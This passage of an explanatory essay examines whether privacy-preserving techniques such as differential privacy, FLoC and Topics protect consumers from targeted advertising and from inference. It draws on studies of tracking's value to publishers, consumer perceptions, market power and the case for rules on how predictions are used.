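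All these models are very small by 2026 standards, and none of them learned from shopping or browsing records. In the closest work on consumer data, the older *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022), Denison and colleagues at Google privately trained models to predict clicks and purchases, and concluded that the method could give both privacy and useful predictions. Predicting clicks depends on patterns shared by many people, so it is a more promising use of private training than recalling trivia. But a firm cannot tell from a model's accuracy at predicting clicks how much revenue it would lose by training privately.

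### What tracking is worth to publishers

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019), in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*, estimated how much more advertisers pay online publishers to reach a visitor they can recognize. They analyzed millions of ad sales by one large US media company and found that advertisers paid 4% more when the visitor had a tracking cookie, an increase of only $0.00008 per ad.

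Laub, Miller and Skiera studied 42 million ads from 111 publishers in *Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*. Ads shown to visitors without tracking sold for about 60% less, but mostly because the visitors, advertisers and publishers differed. After adjusting for this, the difference was 18%. They also found that a visitor's browsing history, which is probably what people least want to share, added almost nothing to the price.

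In a 2019 experiment, Google turned off third-party cookies for randomly chosen visitors to 500 large publishers, and average revenue from those visitors fell by 52%. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) also found a 52% revenue gap for Americans who had opted out of behavioral advertising.

The estimates are even further apart than they look, because the 4% is a gain from adding tracking and the others are losses from removing it. Expressed as gains from adding tracking, the losses of 18% and 52% become 22% and 108%.

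Google has an interest in a high number, but it chose the visitors at random, so the two groups should not have differed in any other way. As with Apple's tracking rule, though, advertisers could move their spending to people they could still track, so the loss might be smaller if nobody had cookies. Removing cookies without replacing them is also a harsher test than replacing them with something more private, as Google later tried to do.

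Acquisti's objection that such studies miss what publishers lost to other sites also applies to his own study. Suppose that before tracking, a newspaper could charge $10 per thousand ads aimed at golfers. Once advertisers can follow golfers to cheaper sites, the newspaper gets $6 per thousand for readers they recognize and $5 for readers they don't. A researcher who compares those two prices will conclude that tracking raises the newspaper's revenue by 20%, when tracking has cut it by 40%.

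Nobody has shown that this happened to real newspapers. The error could also be in the opposite direction. If tracking disappeared everywhere, advertisers might move some of their budgets to television or to search ads, which depend on what a person has just typed. The newspaper could then get less than $5.

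## Whether protecting the data protects the people

Acquisti warns that privacy-preserving analytics are no panacea. This holds even when nobody breaks the protection, because a firm can learn a pattern from people whose records are fully protected and then apply it to someone else.

### Predicting people who are not in the data

Suppose a retailer wants to know which shoppers are pregnant. Among its past customers, 1,000 bought a combination of lotion, vitamins and cotton wool, and 800 of those were pregnant. The retailer trains a simple model on these records with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 0.1. The noise will usually shift a count by no more than 30, so the retailer still learns that about 80% of shoppers with this basket are pregnant. Then Maria, who has never shopped there, buys the same things. The retailer's estimate of the chance that she is pregnant rises from 2%, the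 rate among all shoppers, to about 80%, and it starts sending diaper coupons to her home.

Differential privacy has worked as designed, since Maria's record was not in the training data and had no effect on the model. But the guarantee does not cover the retailer's use of the model on her basket, which the retailer can see in full.

The retailer could instead run the model on Maria's phone, or on encrypted data, and never see what she bought. But if the coupons still arrive, the prediction has affected her, and if she uses one, the retailer learns something about the pregnancy. One in five shoppers with this basket isn't pregnant, and those shoppers will find the mistake hard to correct because every fact the retailer holds about them is true.

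Changing the definition to fix this would be a mistake, because a definition that ruled out inferences from other people's data would also rule out most medical research.

Acquisti and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their 2016 survey, writing that data a person protects "may still be inferable through the analysis of similar individuals" who did not protect theirs. They also pointed out that a merchant can use other customers' past behavior to predict the most a shopper will pay. So if most customers share their data, Varian's shopper may fail to hide her maximum price however carefully she protects her own data.

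Acquisti had helped demonstrate this kind of inference years earlier. *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data* (Acquisti and Gross, 2009) showed that someone who knew when and where an American was born could often narrow down that person's Social Security number, because the government had assigned the numbers in a pattern. Credit agencies were known to accept requests with only seven of the nine digits correct. By that standard, ten or fewer guesses per person would have been enough for 9.2% of numbers issued after 1988, and for 29.1% of those issued in the 25 states with fewer births. Encrypting every database of living people's numbers would not have prevented this. The government began assigning numbers at random in 2011, which removed the pattern from new numbers but did not change existing ones.

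Predictions from consumer data are usually much rougher. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Facebook likes and posts. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43, accounting for up to about 18% of the variation. That is too imprecise to reveal one person's salary, but it could be quite useful to a firm choosing which of a million people to show an ad for a luxury car. Staying off a social network doesn't prevent inference. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (2012), Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues combined members' friendships with their email contacts and could deduce a substantial proportion of the relationships between people who had never joined.

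Language models make this easier because they can draw conclusions from ordinary writing without special training. According to *SPARC* (2026), a paper on identifying speakers from transcripts, Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that such models could infer personal details from 520 real Reddit profiles. The models did not need to have memorized anything about the writers.

Deleting what people wrote may not be enough to protect them, because some language models keep a running numerical summary of the text they process, called the recurrent state. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests whether someone who sees only part of this summary can learn about the writer. The researchers used comments attributed to 300 invented people and took 8,192 numbers from the state of a Qwen model, less than 0.2% of the total. They trained a predictor on the numbers for some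 of the writers, without giving it names or the text of the comments, and tested it on the others. It estimated age to within five years for 47.7% of them, compared with 24.0% for guessing the median age of the training group. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for the median guess.

Language models wrote those comments from made-up profiles, so the figures may not hold for real people. Even so, a company could delete its customers' messages as promised but keep numbers from which it could estimate the customers' ages.

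### Google's replacements for cookies

Google tried to build these techniques into ordinary web advertising. Third-party cookies let an advertising company follow the same browser from site to site. Google planned to remove them from Chrome and give advertisers a more private alternative.

Its first proposal was Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC. Chrome would use a person's browsing history to put them in a cohort with thousands of people who had similar habits. Websites would see the cohort's ID number but not the person's history. This was a form of k-anonymity, with k in the thousands.

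The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that FLoC would make fingerprinting easier. Fingerprinting means recognizing a browser by its combination of settings, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, without using a cookie. Suppose a site is trying to pick out one browser among 100 million. If it learns that the browser belongs to a cohort of 5,000, it only has to distinguish it from the others in that cohort, and a few settings may be enough. A site can therefore help identify a person by combining other information with the cohort number that was meant to hide her in a crowd.

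The group also warned about discrimination, which better protection against fingerprinting would not solve. If the members of a cohort often read about unpaid debts, a payday lender can advertise expensive loans to the whole cohort without knowing anyone's name. The Foundation objected more broadly that any form of targeted advertising can be used to exploit people.

Google shelved FLoC after these protests and proposed Topics. Each week, Chrome would pick a person's main interests, such as fitness or travel, from a fixed list and show advertisers a few of them. The groups of people who shared an interest were much larger than FLoC's cohorts, and people could read the labels. An advertiser who learns that someone likes golf knows far less than one with a list of every page that person has visited, so Topics would have protected people from some real risks. But Cristobal Cheyre, who has worked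 with Acquisti on advertising, told him that Topics "may not change how targeting ultimately operates". Acquisti takes this to mean that people whose identities are protected may still receive offers that are bad for them.

Topics never replaced cookies. In April 2025 Google decided to leave third-party cookies in Chrome, and in October it announced that it would retire Topics and several related tools, citing low adoption. Advertisers had little reason to adopt a less detailed substitute while the cookies still worked.

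### What consumers think of the techniques

Jerath and Miller (2023), in *Using the Dual-Privacy Framework to Understand Consumers' Perceived Privacy Violations*, tested whether Google's approach would make people feel that firms respected their privacy. They randomly assigned 1,751 Americans to read one of seven descriptions of how online advertising might work. Each participant rated how much the practice described violated their privacy, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so).

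| Practice described | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No tracking and no ads | 1.9 |
| No tracking, untargeted ads | 2.1 |
| Ads chosen to match the current page (two versions) | 2.7 |
| Tracking on the device, ads aimed at groups, as in Topics | 4.5 |
| Tracking on the device, ads aimed at individuals | 4.6 |
| Ordinary behavioral advertising, with data leaving the device | 5.2 |

Keeping the data on the device lowered the rating, but by less than a quarter of the difference between ordinary behavioral advertising and no tracking at all. Aiming ads at groups instead of individuals made no significant difference. Matching ads to the page lowered it much more, and people who were not being tracked hardly cared whether they saw ads. The researchers got similar results in two more American studies and one in the European Union.

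Another 250 people read about tracking with no ads. They gave it 5.9, the worst rating of any, perhaps because they wondered what else the data could be for. This suggests that people object to more than the ads.

The participants rated short descriptions and may have underestimated the benefits of keeping data on a device. A hacker who breaks into an advertising company can't steal browsing histories that the company never received. So how violated people feel is an imperfect guide to how exposed they are. But the ratings show that a firm can make a real technical improvement without resolving most of its customers' objection.

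In *No Cookies For You!* (2025), Martin, Nissenbaum and Shmatikov argue that the customers' view has merit. They examine three principles behind large technology companies' privacy techniques: limit other companies' access to personal data, use inferences while keeping as little raw data as possible, and never let the data leave the user's device. They accept for the sake of argument that the techniques achieve all this, but object that a company can follow the principles and still violate privacy.

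The second principle is the easiest to fault. If Maria's retailer deletes her purchases and keeps only the label "probably pregnant", it holds less data about her, but the label is more sensitive than a receipt for lotion and vitamins. Martin and colleagues also ran a series of surveys that asked people to judge short scenarios with varying details. They found a surprising gap between the three principles and what people expected of companies.

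People can also trust a technique too much. In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Agahari, Dirksen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,457 people in Britain about selling data from their cars, such as routes and speeds, through an online marketplace. One group read that the marketplace would hold the data and give buyers only summary statistics. Another read that it would use multiparty computation. The rest read about "Data Computation Protection", a technology the researchers had made up.

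On a five-point scale, willingness to share averaged 2.83 in the first group, 3.08 with multiparty computation and 3.02 with the invented technology. Trust in the buyers rose from 2.96 to 3.16 and 3.12 respectively, and the sense of control over the data rose by more than half a point with both technologies. The real and invented technologies did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

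The descriptions promised similar protections, so it was reasonable for the participants to respond to the promise. But almost none of them could have checked whether a company was keeping it, and the promise made them only slightly more willing to share.

This result complicates Acquisti's argument that protection can increase the supply of data, because people respond to the protection they believe they have. A dishonest marketplace could collect the extra data without paying for any cryptography, at least until someone exposed it, and an honest competitor would have trouble proving it was different. Someone with access to the system would have to verify the claims before consumers could reward honest firms.

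### Privacy measures and market power

A firm may also adopt a privacy measure because it hurts competitors. In 2021 Sokol and Zhu argued that Apple's restrictions on tracking in iPhone apps harmed competition and consumers "under the guise of protecting privacy". Others have similar doubts about Topics. Suppose a company owns both a popular browser and a large advertising business. If it stops other companies from following people across the web, but still knows what its own users search for and watch, advertisers will have more reason to buy from it. This may give consumers some privacy while strengthening the company's monopoly.

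In 2022, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to design its replacements for cookies in ways that favored its own advertising business. The authority released Google from those commitments in October 2025, after Google had decided to keep cookies.

Acquisti calls the concern valid but cautions critics that market power comes from particular measures firms adopt on the pretext of privacy, and is not inherent in protecting privacy. He is right that privacy doesn't have to favor large firms. For example, a rule that stopped the browser's owner from using its own search records for advertising would protect people without giving the owner this advantage.

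But his reply is not very reassuring when the dominant firm chooses the measure. That firm will prefer techniques that restrict other companies' data to ones that restrict its own. Limiting access by outsiders, the first principle that Martin and colleagues criticize, tends to favor whichever company already has the most data. A regulator therefore needs to examine who loses access and who keeps it, even if the technique is sound.

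### The products in targeted ads

Some harms from advertising would remain even if no firm could exploit its position in this way. Advertisers often defend targeting by saying that people are more likely to click on targeted ads. In slides titled *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Acquisti replies that clicks mainly show that ads save people the trouble of searching. Whether a shopper is better off also depends on the price she pays and the seller she buys from.

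In two experiments, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) had each participant evaluate products from ads aimed at them, competing products from ordinary search results, and products from ads aimed at other people. The researchers recorded prices, used outside ratings of the sellers, and asked participants about the products' quality and relevance and whether they would buy them.

Acquisti reports that buying from a targeted ad instead of a search result made a shopper more likely to end up with a lower-quality seller and raised the price she could expect to pay. These drawbacks could outweigh the time the ad saved her. Jiang, who discussed the study at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, described the price increase as only potential. She noted that small sellers may benefit from targeted ads, and that the experiments covered only people using Chrome on desktop computers.

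The comparison with search results does not prove that targeting caused the difference. Sellers have to recover the cost of any kind of ad, and those with poor reputations may need ads because they rank badly in search. But neither explanation gives much reason to expect that hiding identities would help. Under Topics, a low-quality seller of golf clubs could still have paid to reach people who like golf without knowing who they were, and those people could still have bought overpriced clubs from it.

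### What needs rules on use

The techniques are most useful against people who should not see the data at all, such as a hacker, a curious employee or someone trying to work out Maria's record from a published table. Rules against misuse give little protection once a criminal has the data.

The harder cases involve a firm that obtains a prediction legitimately and uses it against the person it describes. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Answers*, companies are using personal data to offer neighbors different discounts and to work out the lowest salary someone would accept. Suppose an employer uses a model to predict that an applicant who would normally get $70,000 will take $62,000. Even if the model satisfied the strictest privacy guarantee for everyone in its training data, the applicant would still lose $8,000 a year. To prevent this, a law would have to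 forbid employers from using such predictions to set pay, whether they bought the applicant's data, collected it themselves or inferred it from other people.

A rule of this kind needs its own justification, because some uses of the same prediction are welcome. Few shoppers would object if a pharmacy used the pregnancy model to warn them about an unsafe medicine. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti point out in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* that supporters of regulating targeted ads have relied mainly on ethical and legal arguments, while the industry has relied on economic ones. They examine the economic evidence on both sides. Evidence of higher prices and worse sellers could support restrictions on particular uses, if other researchers find the same effects.

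Enforcing the rule might require some of the data that the techniques hide. To check whether a retailer charges pregnant shoppers more, an inspector has to compare prices with information about who is pregnant. The retailer may not have that information, and a clinic should not hand it over. Multiparty computation could let the retailer and the clinic calculate average prices for pregnant shoppers and for others without showing each other their records. The inspector would still need the legal power to make the retailer take part.
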